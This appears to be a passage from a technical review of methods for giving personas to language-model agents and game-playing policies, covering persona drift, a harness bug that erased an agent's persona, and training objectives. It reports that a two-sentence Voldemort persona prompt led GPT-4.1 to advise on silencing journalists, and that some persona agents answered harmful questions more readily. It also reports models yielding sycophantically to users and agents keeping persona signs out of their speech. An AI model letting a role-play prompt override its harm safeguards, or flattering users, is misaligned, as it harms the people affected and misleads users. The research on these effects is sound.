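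Adding relevant detail to a persona doesn't help on every test. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compares three kinds of persona: plain, primed on security and privacy in general, and primed on the particular scenario. The scenario-primed agents did 1.9 points better on tests of behaviour but fell 17 points short of the best method on tests of attitudes. One behaviour test varied whether a request for personal information came with a link to a privacy policy. The scenario-primed agents gave false information 21% of the time with the link and 100% without it, which matched the published effect in people. Agents primed on security and privacy in general were distrustful in both cases. On one attitude test, however, the scenario-primed agents nearly all gave the same answer, while the others varied about as much as people do.

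Telling the model how people decide can help too. Adding an account of how people weigh privacy against benefits, with limited attention and knowledge, raised scores for simulated behaviour by about 3 points on average. Agents stopped applying blanket rules, such as never sharing personal information online, and began to consider who might see the information.

### Four ways to make one Voldemort

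*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of giving GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The first put 32 biographical examples in the prompt. The second used a two-sentence prompt telling the model to be Voldemort, speak in his voice and answer every question in character. The other two used fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal parameters. In one of these, the persona was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a certain tag.

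All four gave Voldemort's name when asked who they were, but their answers differed much more when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The table also gives two scores between 0 and 1. Depth measures how firmly the agent claims to be the persona, including when asked to step out of character. Value drift measures how far its answers to morally loaded prompts move towards harm.

| Method | Answer about the journalists | Depth | Value drift |
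|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | Refuses to help | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with a tag | Proposes restrictive laws and criminal charges | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, without a tag | Proposes finding compromising secrets | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence instruction | Advises turning the public against them, in Voldemort's voice | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The single answers can mislead. The tagged version gave a harmful answer, but on average it drifted as little as the version that refused. The two versions with the least drift also gave up the name more easily under pressure, so the four versions differed in more than their behaviour.

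When Berczi and colleagues cut the instruction down to "You are Lord Voldemort", depth was still 0.85 but drift fell to 0.18. With four longer instructions that told the model to stay in character, drift was between 0.56 and 0.66. The name was enough to make the model claim the identity, but most of the change in its advice came from the explicit request to answer as Voldemort.

Five of the six components of value drift count refusals and harmful or misaligned answers, so it isn't a general measure of how well an agent carries its persona. A Marie Curie persona, which Berczi and colleagues included as a harmless control, could score high on depth and almost zero on drift, as a faithful Curie should. The measure works for Voldemort because refusing to help a tyrant would be out of character for him, but it would reveal little about a simulated accountant.

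Results also depended on the model and on the wording of the questions. With the two-sentence instruction, Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. When asked about its identity, Claude mostly kept answering as the assistant and seldom refused. On a test of whether Voldemort would make excuses for knowing about modern things, the score was 0.94 with a leading question and 0.55 with an open one. The scores in the table come from the open versions. A language model assigned them, and a second model's scores for the same answers agreed closely.

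### From self-description to choice

Han and colleagues tested personas less extreme than Voldemort and closer to those that researchers use for simulated people. They used twelve assistant-trained models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o. They prompted the models with lists of trait words to try to make them agreeable in one experiment and self-controlled in the other, using three styles of prompt for each trait. The models then filled in personality questionnaires and did a task that the trait should affect.

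The task for agreeableness measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it yielded to the user's view. The task for self-control was a card game about risk, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty.

Han and colleagues then tested whether a statistical model could identify from the results whether the prompt had contained the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by between 37 and 81, depending on the style of prompt. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by between 0.95 and 1.4, where 1 means no information. The pattern was the same for self-control, where the multipliers were 9 to 18 for the questionnaire and 0.87 to 1.2 for the card game.

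A likely reason is that the questionnaire uses nearly the same words as the prompt. A model told that it is kind and cooperative needs little inference to agree that it is considerate. The prompt doesn't mention cards, so the model must infer that a self-controlled person would stop turning them over sooner. In terms of the formula above, the description strongly favours one questionnaire answer but hardly favours one number of cards over another.

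Han and colleagues based their expectations about people on earlier psychological research. That research indicates which way agreeableness should push behaviour, but not how much more often an agreeable person would give way on these particular dilemmas. If agreeable people would give way only slightly more often, a small effect is correct and the questionnaire result is exaggerated. Either way, the experiment shows that the questionnaire can't replace the behavioural test.

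The self-ratings that models give without a special persona also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models rated statements about themselves and then responded to situations in which those statements applied. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. The relationship also varies by task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives two correlations between self-report and behaviour for each task. Both were positive for honesty (0.67 and 0.53) and negative for a test of implicit social bias (−0.59 and −0.66). For sycophancy, one was 0.47 and the other about zero. Researchers who want to use self-reports in place of behavioural tests would therefore have to check them against behaviour for every task, which removes most of the benefit.

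### Two agents in conversation

Questionnaires and card games involve one agent at a time. In conversation, an agent also has to respond to another speaker, who may pull it towards a different tone. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents debate 100 topics, such as whether governments should provide free public transport. Each agent's prompt rated it high or low on five traits: agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. The prompt also told the agent to express these traits without naming them and to keep each turn under 50 words. GPT-4o took part in every debate, with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B or a DeepSeek model as its partner. The researchers then presented the debates to other language models as human debates and had them guess the ratings.

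Three of these judges recognised high agreeableness, high openness and high conscientiousness more than 90% of the time, but they were much worse at recognising low ratings on those traits. A judge that always answered "high" would be right about every high persona, so the 90% means little without the accuracy on low personas. For extraversion and neuroticism, the judges had the opposite bias and seldom answered "high".

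The mistakes make the debaters look more agreeable, open, conscientious and calm than their prompts required, which is close to the character that assistant training produces. Either the debaters drifted towards that character or the judges expected to see it. Bhandari and colleagues raise both possibilities for neuroticism, but they can't tell them apart with their design. The choice of judge does affect the results, since a fifth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, was better than the others at recognising low openness and low conscientiousness but poor at recognising high levels of either. Agreement among the judges was weakest for extraversion, at 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

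Bhandari and colleagues also used a program that counts words in psychological categories, so the judges' expectations could not affect the result. By this measure, GPT-4o's language matched its assigned level of agreeableness 68% and 65% of the time with two of its partners, but only 52% with DeepSeek. No model's language matched its assigned level of openness more than 51% of the time. With only two possible ratings, these figures are not far from guessing. The drop with DeepSeek suggests that the partner affects how much of a persona shows, but DeepSeek also followed the instructions poorly, and debating an erratic partner is a different task. People also adjust to their partners, so judging how much adjustment is too much would require a comparison with human debaters.

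### A hundred rounds later

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to a persona in a long conversation. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

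The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the same test questions each time. Any change in the answers must come from the conversation before them. A language model scored how well the agents kept to the character's knowledge and style, and whether they avoided mentioning that they were AI. Its ratings were within one point of a human rater's on a five-point scale in 94% of the cases checked.

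All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted help with tasks. The agents' answers in personality interviews moved away from the characters' known traits and towards the traits the same model showed without a persona. By the last round there were also 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character from the plain model, such as "Gaston" together with "fights" for the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. After 102 rounds of being interviewed as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

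As their personas faded, the agents behaved more like the default assistant, which made them more useful in some respects. At the start, they followed general instructions less well than the model without a persona and were more likely to answer harmful questions, but both differences shrank over time. A developer who tracked only answer quality could therefore see an improvement and miss the loss of the persona.

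Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the description at its start. The difference between interviews and tasks suggests a more specific explanation, that interview questions keep calling for the character, while a task such as writing a recipe calls for what the assistant does best. Lu and colleagues found a related pattern in models without personas, where the content of the latest user message predicted well how close the model's activations were to the assistant's end. Technical questions and bounded tasks kept them there, while emotional disclosures or demands for self-reflection drew them away. On either account, a persona should last longest when the conversation keeps giving the agent a reason to use it.

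Larger models lost less of their characters, though even the largest lost some. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may stay in character longer. Very few users have conversations of 100 rounds, but simulated people in a town or a long-running panel could easily have them.

### When showing the persona is a mistake

*MafiaPersona* (2026) tests agents that have something to lose by staying in character, unlike the characters in *Persistent Personas?*. In Mafia, a party game, a few players secretly work against the rest, and the others try to identify them. Seven agents play, and the rules make survival harder for an agent whose speech reveals its traits. Each prompt describes the persona in three layers: the trait, the behaviour that goes with it, and how it applies in the game.

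The highly neurotic persona increased nervousness in every model tested, across five companies, by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations. These effects are very large, yet Bhandari and colleagues' judges often missed the same trait. The prompts may explain much of the contrast. "Neuroticism: High" doesn't specify what a nervous debater would say about public transport, whereas the three-layer prompt describes the behaviour and the game provides something to be nervous about.

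But one conspicuous trait doesn't make a whole persona recognisable. Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed with each other only 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers also examined 697 records of the agents' private reasoning and found signs of the persona that the agents had kept out of their speech. Hiding these signs may be realistic, since a nervous card player tries to look calm. Someone who judged such an agent only by its table talk would conclude that it had lost its persona, when it was hiding it.

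### The agent that stopped being Paul

Paul was an agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user on the chat service Discord. In February 2026, after a series of "heartbeats" (scheduled messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing), it replied to an ordinary greeting as though Paul were somebody else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tried to reconstruct the failure, starting from the hypothesis that the repetitive automated exchanges had gradually displaced the persona.

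That idea failed when Fraile Navarro ran 46 tests with heartbeats and the persona in place, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, and the model stayed Paul in all of them. The cause was in the software around the model, which sent the persona text with the command that started a session but not with the commands that resumed one. A logging program showed that the standing instructions shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 earlier messages stayed in place. The model could still read the conversation in which it had been Paul, but its instructions no longer included the persona.

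The main variable then became whether the software re-sent the persona text on each turn. In the central experiment, each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. None of the 20 sessions with the persona text on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only on the first turn did. In the failed sessions, the model treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the Discord channel, or answered the user with the stock reply to a heartbeat. All ten first-turn-only sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so there was no sign that the problem built up gradually.

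The agent sometimes kept the persona after losing the text. In 20 further sessions, a conversation with a person that included many references to Paul replaced the heartbeats, and the agent stayed in character every time, even though the text was missing when it answered the test message. Both who was talking and what they talked about had changed, so we can't tell which change preserved the persona. Putting the text back when the test message arrived restored Paul in all ten sessions, and did so in all ten again when Fraile Navarro removed a hint in the text that the channel was Discord. In five more sessions, he removed the text and then restored it within the same conversation, and each time the agent went from treating Paul as someone else to speaking as Paul.

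The original user had told the agent that he was reading its messages on Discord, and it had seemed to recover at once. The same correction worked in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and the recovery could be superficial. Fraile Navarro asked agents that were chatting normally again, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had the persona text throughout. He revised the scoring rule for these counts after the coders disagreed about answers naming both Paul and Claude, but the original rule gave nearly the same split, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, the greeting left out Paul's name, and ten agents without the persona text replied normally but said they were Claude when asked.

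This is the reverse of what happened when an agent was told only to be Voldemort and took on the name but little of the behaviour. Paul's user could have an ordinary conversation with an agent that no longer answered to the name Paul. Self-identification and conduct therefore need separate tests, and passing one is weak evidence about the other.

Fraile Navarro studied one model and one set of surrounding software, with at most 15 closely spaced heartbeats. Under those conditions, re-sending the persona was enough to keep Paul's identity. It would not necessarily preserve a persona's voice or opinions over a longer run, since in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, personas faded even with their descriptions in the prompt at every round. Anyone who runs simulated people over several sessions can easily check whether the persona still reaches the model by logging the full text sent on each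 turn, which the visible conversation doesn't show.

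## How a reinforcement-learning policy is given a persona

A control policy receives its persona as a list of numbers with every observation, so it can't lose the description halfway through a session as the agent Paul did. But at the start of training, it hasn't learned how those numbers should affect its behaviour. If the game rewards characters for eating when hungry and sleeping when tired, one routine will work for all of them, and the policy may learn to ignore the persona. Training therefore has to make the policy's behaviour depend on the persona. A designer can write a separate goal for each character type, as Holmgård and colleagues did for their treasure collector, but that means new work for every character. Alternatively, the designer can reward the policy for behaviour that would let an observer infer the persona.

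### Rewarding a policy for being recognisable

Researchers tried this before anyone used written personas. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without giving them a task. Their method, DIAYN, draws a code $z$ at random from a fixed set at the start of each run, and the policy receives this code at every step. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the situation $s$ the robot has reached and gives each code a probability $q(z \mid s)$. The policy's reward is

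$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing the code. Suppose there are 16 equally likely codes and the logarithm is in base 2. If the discriminator can only guess, it gives the true code a probability of 1/16 and the reward is 0. If it is certain of the true code, the reward is 4. The discriminator trains at the same time, so the two networks cooperate: one learns to behave recognisably and the other learns to recognise it.

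The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and situation. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts it into an effective number of behaviours, $2^{r}$, where $r$ is the average reward in bits, averaged over runs. An average of 3 bits means the policy has learned the equivalent of eight perfectly distinguishable behaviours, even if it has 16 codes.

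DIAYN also rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. This makes the behaviours more distinct, since a robot that moves at random near the states another code visits will soon enter them. With no other guidance, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

None of the codes has a meaning in advance. Code 7 might come to stand for a backflip because the two networks happened to converge on that meaning. Hong points out that a designer who wanted an introverted accountant would have to search for a code that produced behavior like hers, and there might not be one.

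The networks can also settle on differences too small to be useful. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged this risk and added the randomness bonus partly because of it. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) shows that a policy can maximise this kind of reward without any interesting behaviour. A four-legged robot, for example, can signal its code through its joint angles. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) attributes this to how easily neural networks detect minor numerical differences. The discriminator could therefore identify every code correctly even if the robot appeared to a person to be standing still.

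### From a description to 64 numbers

Hong's persona-conditioned shared policy (PCSP) replaces the random code with numbers computed from a written description. The main version of the game has four characters on a six-by-six grid. They have eight needs, including hunger, sleep and company, and twenty actions, some of which differ only in style, such as eating quickly or slowly and resting alone or with others. Hong combined fifteen personality types with twenty occupations to get 300 descriptions, and kept 60 out of training.

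The learned layer reduces the 1,024 fixed numbers that a language model gives for each description, $\hat{e}_p$, to the policy's 64 as follows:

$$e_p = \frac{BA\hat{e}_p}{\lVert BA\hat{e}_p \rVert}.$$

The matrix $A$ condenses the 1,024 numbers to 16, $B$ expands the 16 to 64, and the division scales the result to length 1. This is a low-rank projection, so all the information the policy receives about a persona passes through those 16 numbers. The two matrices have 17,408 trainable values, compared with 65,536 for a direct conversion from 1,024 to 64.

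Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that distances between personas reflect differences in behaviour. In a twelve-action version of the game, the rank correlation between these distances and differences was 0.384 before training the projection and 0.728 afterwards.

The policy is a small network that computes the probability of each action from the character's situation. In the standard design, each layer computes a list of numbers $h$, and the persona supplies a multiplier and an offset for every number in it:

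$$h' = \gamma(e_p) \odot h + \beta(e_p).$$

For example, if one of these numbers changes when other characters are nearby, the persona can amplify it for a sociable character and suppress it for a solitary one. A simpler design, concatenation, appends the 64 persona numbers to the observation, and the policy learns during training how to use them.

### The three parts of the objective

Training lowers the sum of three losses:

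$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consist}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss from proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it earned more reward than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy. The algorithm itself does not involve personas.

The consistency term does the job of DIAYN's discriminator. It uses a formula known as InfoNCE:

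$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consist}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(g(\tau), e_p)/T)}{\sum_{p'} \exp(\text{sim}(g(\tau), e_{p'})/T)}.$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, a network that processes a trajectory $\tau$ step by step and summarises it in 64 numbers, and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between that summary and a persona's 64 numbers. The numerator measures the match with the true persona, and the denominator sums the matches with all the personas in the batch. The fraction is therefore the probability the encoder assigns to the true persona, and the loss is zero when that probability is 1. The constant $T$, set at 0.07, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A persona whose similarity is 0.14 higher than another's gets $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times the probability.

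Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that $\log K$ minus the average InfoNCE loss is a lower bound on mutual information, where $K$ is the number of personas in the batch. The bound cannot exceed $\log K$, and it is close to the true value only when the network that scores the matches is good. A bad encoder gives a low figure even if the behaviour reveals the persona completely.

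The diversity term compares what different personas would do in the same situation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s, e_p) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, e_p)}{\pi(a \mid s, e_{p'})}\right].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two personas give every action the same probability. If one persona always eats in a certain situation and another eats 5% of the time, the divergence of the first from the second is $\ln 20$, about 3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Because of the minus sign, training increases the divergence. The term does not depend on the personas' descriptions, so it pushes two similar introverts apart just as it does an introvert and an extravert.

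Only the consistency term ties behaviour to the text, but it is unclear how this term affects the policy. A trajectory consists of randomly drawn actions, and ordinary gradient training can't pass the encoder's error back through them. DIAYN avoids the problem by using the discriminator's score as the policy's reward. Hong describes no such reward, and according to a caption, the other two terms optimise the policy. If the caption is accurate, the consistency term trains the encoder and the projection, and influences the policy only by changing the persona numbers the policy receives.

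### How recognisable the characters were

The table shows results for the main version of the game, where a random guess among the 60 held-out personas would be right 1.7% of the time.

| Policy | Reward | Held-out personas identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 104.1 | 17.0% |
| Full objective, with concatenation | 107.0 | 28.3% |
| Without the diversity term | 122.1 | 16.0% |
| Without the consistency term | 118.4 | 1.7% |
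| No persona input | 100.3 | – |

A score of 17.0% is ten times chance. By Fano's inequality, it implies at least 0.37 bits of information about the persona, out of the 5.9 needed to single out one of 60. For concatenation, the lower bound is 0.83 bits. But concatenation's advantage applies to characters with new occupations. When Hong held out personality types instead, the standard design did better, at 20.3%.

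Removing the diversity term had little effect on identification. In the twelve-action version, this cut the average divergence between personas from 5.87 to 0.39 nats, but identification fell only from 19.3% to 14.7%. This may be because small differences at each step can add up over a whole trajectory.

Identification was much weaker in a larger game with 16 characters, 500 personas and the same twenty actions. The policy's score on 100 held-out personas averaged 4.0% over three training runs, compared with 1.0% by chance. That score guarantees only 0.04 bits of information, so the larger number of candidates doesn't explain the drop.

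Hong also trained policies for three games in Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games built around social dilemmas. Hong used ten personas for training and two new ones, "fast mover" and "spinner", for testing. In eleven training runs, the encoder never ranked either new persona first when it was the correct one. Ten personas are probably too few for a policy to learn how descriptions relate to behaviour in general.

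In another test, Hong wrote 50 personas modelled on game characters and original design briefs, and compared each character's three most frequent actions with the actions its description was meant to produce. At least two matched for 22 personas, one matched for 21, and none matched for seven. Hong estimates that two matches would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the 22 are good evidence that the policy can follow unfamiliar descriptions. The single matches are weak evidence, because the 9% figure implies about four intended actions per persona, and three actions picked at random from twenty would include at least one of those four about half the time.

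The forced-choice test adds judgments from thirty people who had no part in the training. They were right 68.0% of the time on average, but results varied widely between items. At least 80% of them were right on 15 items, while the others were less clear or, in five cases, misleading. The reported confidence interval, 64.9% to 71.0%, treats their 900 judgments as independent. Because the items differed so much, accuracy on a new set of 30 items could easily fall outside that interval. Still, people matched many of the full policy's trajectories to their descriptions. They didn't see any trajectories from the policy trained without the consistency term.

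### The same policy in a game engine

Hong then used the trained policy to control 64 characters in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. The policy chose an intention, such as eating quickly, and conventional game code found a suitable place and moved the character there.

The persona had a large effect. Hong counted how often each character performed each action and correlated the counts between characters. The average correlation was 0.368 with personas and 0.990 when the persona numbers were all set to zero. Without personas, the characters also crowded into the same places, and 13.3% of their decisions failed.

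But the characters didn't always do what the policy chose. In one session, leisure and study made up 63% of what the policy preferred but 4% of what the characters completed, while resting rose from 3% to 48%. When a character's first choice was unavailable, the game code sent it to whatever was free. A policy can therefore carry its persona even when players can't see it in the character's behavior.

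The personas also lasted beyond the length of a training episode. Hong picked four that behaved very differently and ran them for thirty minutes. Three kept returning to their main activity, which was the most common one in 47% to 57% of the minutes. The fourth rested throughout, which is consistent but not very lifelike. The language models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study lost their personas as the conversation got longer, but this policy has no memory in which the persona could fade.

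### Lost persona or untrained reader?

Hong's central claim is that the consistency term makes trajectories reveal their persona. The evidence is the fall from 17.0% to 1.7% without that term, and similar falls in the other versions. On this account, the policy learned to pursue reward in ways unrelated to the persona, and the higher reward hid the failure.

Removing the term also left the encoder untrained, because no other part of the objective trains it. If the encoder was the reader in the identification test, a score at chance for the policy trained without the term would be weak evidence about that policy.

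Hong doesn't fully specify the reader. For the grid-game test, Hong mentions only a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record according to the most similar known examples, and doesn't explain how it measures similarity. In Melting Pot, the reader is the encoder, and Hong says those tests follow the same protocol as the grid game. Hong also notes that in the larger grid game, without the consistency term, the trajectory and persona numbers "receive no alignment signal". The encoder was therefore probably the reader in all the tests.

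How much the objection matters depends on what the classifier compared. If it matched a trajectory's summary directly to the personas' 64 numbers, an untrained encoder could only produce random matches. If it compared trajectories with each other, even an untrained encoder would preserve some of their differences, so a score at chance would be stronger evidence against the policy.

Strouse and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in DIAYN. A discriminator may fail because two codes lead to overlapping behaviour, or because it hasn't had enough training on the situations it is given. To distinguish these causes, they train several discriminators from different starting points. Undertrained discriminators tend to give different predictions, while well-trained ones give similarly uncertain predictions when the behaviours overlap.

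Even a trained classifier can fail to detect information that is still present in a network. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network on tweets alongside a classifier that predicted the writer's race from the network's internal numbers, and they trained the network to make those predictions fail. The classifier's final accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier with the same design, trained from scratch on the same data, reached 56.0%, so the internal numbers still contained information about race.

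### Signs that the persona was still there

The Melting Pot results suggest that information about the persona survived. The table compares policies trained with and without the consistency term. Chance is 10%, and the divergence, in nats, is averaged over pairs of personas.

| Game | Identified, with term | Identified, without | Divergence, with term | Divergence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
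| Commons Harvest | 56.4% | 7.1% | 2.11 | 5.82 |
| Clean Up | 69.0% | 9.5% | 1.01 | 2.91 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 62.5% | 12.5% | 2.87 | 4.54 |

Personas differed more in their choice of actions when the term was missing. Hong concludes that the policies were different but that the trajectories no longer encoded the persona. It is hard for both to be true. The way the world responds to an action is the same for every persona, so it cancels when one compares how likely a trajectory is under two of them:

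$$\log \frac{P(\tau \mid p)}{P(\tau \mid p')} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, p)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, p')}.$$

If $p$ is the true persona, each step adds to the log-odds in its favour, on average, the KL divergence between the two personas in that situation. In Clean Up without the term, the average was 2.91 nats. Ten steps at that average would favour the true persona by odds of about four trillion to one. A few extreme situations or pairs may inflate the average, and Hong measured it in only 64 situations. Even so, a reader who knew how the policy acts under each persona should have done far better than chance.

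The rewards in the main grid game also suggest that the policy without the consistency term was using its persona to earn extra reward. Part of the reward is for actions that suit the character's personality, so a policy that ignored the persona should have earned about as much as the one with no persona input, which earned 100.3. The policy without the consistency term earned 118.4.

In the game engine, characters run by the policy without the term were also slightly less alike, with an average correlation of 0.312, compared with 0.379 for the full policy. Their behaviour matched the similarities among personas more closely, with a rank correlation between persona distance and behavioural difference of 0.569, compared with 0.236 to 0.257 for the full policy. Hong attributes the full policy's low figure to crowding and rerouting in the engine, but the policy without the term ran in the same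 engine.

Some evidence supports Hong. In the larger twelve-action game, removing the term lowered this correlation from 0.725 to 0.253. Hong interprets this as "unstructured divergence", meaning that personas behave differently but not in ways that follow their descriptions. But in the smaller twelve-action game, the correlation fell only from 0.728 to 0.638, while identification dropped to chance. The measure also relies on distances between persona numbers that training may itself have shaped, so a high value may show only that similar inputs produce similar behaviour.

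Overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that the persona disappears from behaviour without the consistency term. The term may still help connect behaviour with descriptions in a way that carries over to new personas, a narrower claim that matters more to a designer.

### What a new reader would settle

A fair test would freeze both policies, record trajectories from each, and train a new reader from scratch on each set. To test the narrower claim, each new reader should learn to match trajectories to descriptions using the 240 training personas, then be tested on the 60 held-out ones. If the matching succeeded with the full policy and failed with the one trained without the term, Hong would be right that the term makes behaviour traceable to the text. If it worked equally well with both, the term had mainly been training the original reader.

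The closest thing to such a test in Hong's results is an experiment that used an encoder trained on one Melting Pot game to identify personas in another. The encoder trained on Clean Up was right 17.9% of the time on Commons Harvest, and the one trained on Commons Harvest was right 6.0% of the time on Clean Up. Chance was 10% in both cases. These low scores might mean that each encoder and its policy had developed a private signal, but they might equally reflect the difference between the games.

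A reader need not be a trained network. Poole and colleagues show that the probabilities that produced the data, if known, can replace the trained scorer in the InfoNCE bound. Here the policy supplies those probabilities, so anyone who has its weights can calculate how likely the recorded actions were under each persona and choose the persona that makes them most likely. This would show whether the actions carry information about the persona in any form, including in details no player would notice, like the angle of a joint.

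A reader can also compare agents' habits directly. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Playstyle Distance, which groups similar situations and compares two agents' choices only in situations both have met. Lin and Chiu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, refined the measure and identified playing styles in racing and Atari games with more than 90% accuracy from fewer than 512 recorded choices. The measure needs sample records of each persona, so it can show that characters have distinct habits but not that those habits fit their descriptions.

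The obvious step is to repeat the forced-choice test with trajectories from the policy without the consistency term. If people again scored about 68%, a game studio could leave the term out.

### Characters written by hand

Even a complete success on these tests would concern fictional people. In the main version of the game, Hong gave each action a personality profile, written by hand, and added to the reward

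$$r_{\text{style}} = 0.3 \cos(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{s}_a),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ holds the persona's scores on five personality traits and $\mathbf{s}_a$ is the profile of action $a$. If the profile for resting alone is introverted, introverted characters earn more by resting alone. Hong kept this reward in place when removing the consistency term, so it can't explain the difference between the two policies. But it does help to explain why people recognise the characters. They may share the designer's idea of what an introvert does, whether or not real introverts spend their days that way.

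The same caution applies to *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which built 16 personality types into the training of agents for 25 text-based games. Agents with types high in openness performed markedly better. This result applies to agents trained on a particular version of openness, and only tests with human players could show whether open people are better at these games.

Policies can also learn a style of play from examples. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) uses imitation because many human play styles are difficult to express as a reward. If the examples come from real players, researchers can keep some of each player's recordings out of training and compare the policy with them. They can't do this for a character assembled from a personality type and a job title.

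## Training language models to hold a persona

Developers also train language models to hold a persona, partly because a prompted model keeps many of the assistant's habits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in conversations with customer-service agents. The agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once, cooperated when the agents made mistakes and never got really angry. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests avoiding such problems by using models that have had no assistant training. The more common approach is to train the assistant further.

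Developers can train a model further through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example texts, or reinforcement learning, in which it receives a score as a reward for texts it writes itself. Either way, the developer has to decide what counts as a good answer. That standard can come from the persona description, records of what people did, or success at a task.

### Rewarding agreement with the description

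In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues wanted to simulate people on whom developers could train AI tutors and therapists. Prompted models simulated people poorly. Simulated patients with depression cheered up after a few turns, and a simulated student in earlier work was easily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach. The researchers trained models for three roles: a patient talking to a therapist, a student talking to a teacher, and a person chatting with a stranger. A second model, which they left unchanged, played the other speaker.

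They measured consistency in three ways:

- prompt-to-line: the share of the agent's lines that fit its persona description;
- line-to-line: the share that don't conflict with the agent's earlier lines;
- question-and-answer: how often the agent correctly answers multiple-choice questions about its persona during the conversation.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged all three. Line-to-line consistency turned out to be a poor guide, because for some models it rose in longer conversations while agreement with the persona fell. An agent that has settled into the wrong character can still agree with itself. The researchers therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. For a persona $P$ and lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, it is

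$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent and 0 if it finds a contradiction. The judge sees the persona and a single line, without the rest of the conversation.

Training started with supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on simulated conversations. The model then held new conversations, and the judge scored each line. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm Hong used for game characters, then made high-scoring lines more likely. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency at each stage.

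| Role | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report gains of 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6% relative to the scores before training. For the chat partner, fine-tuning alone produced almost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning mattered for the other two roles, especially the patient. In conversations of 60 lines, the patient still scored 0.877 after training, compared with 0.571 without it.

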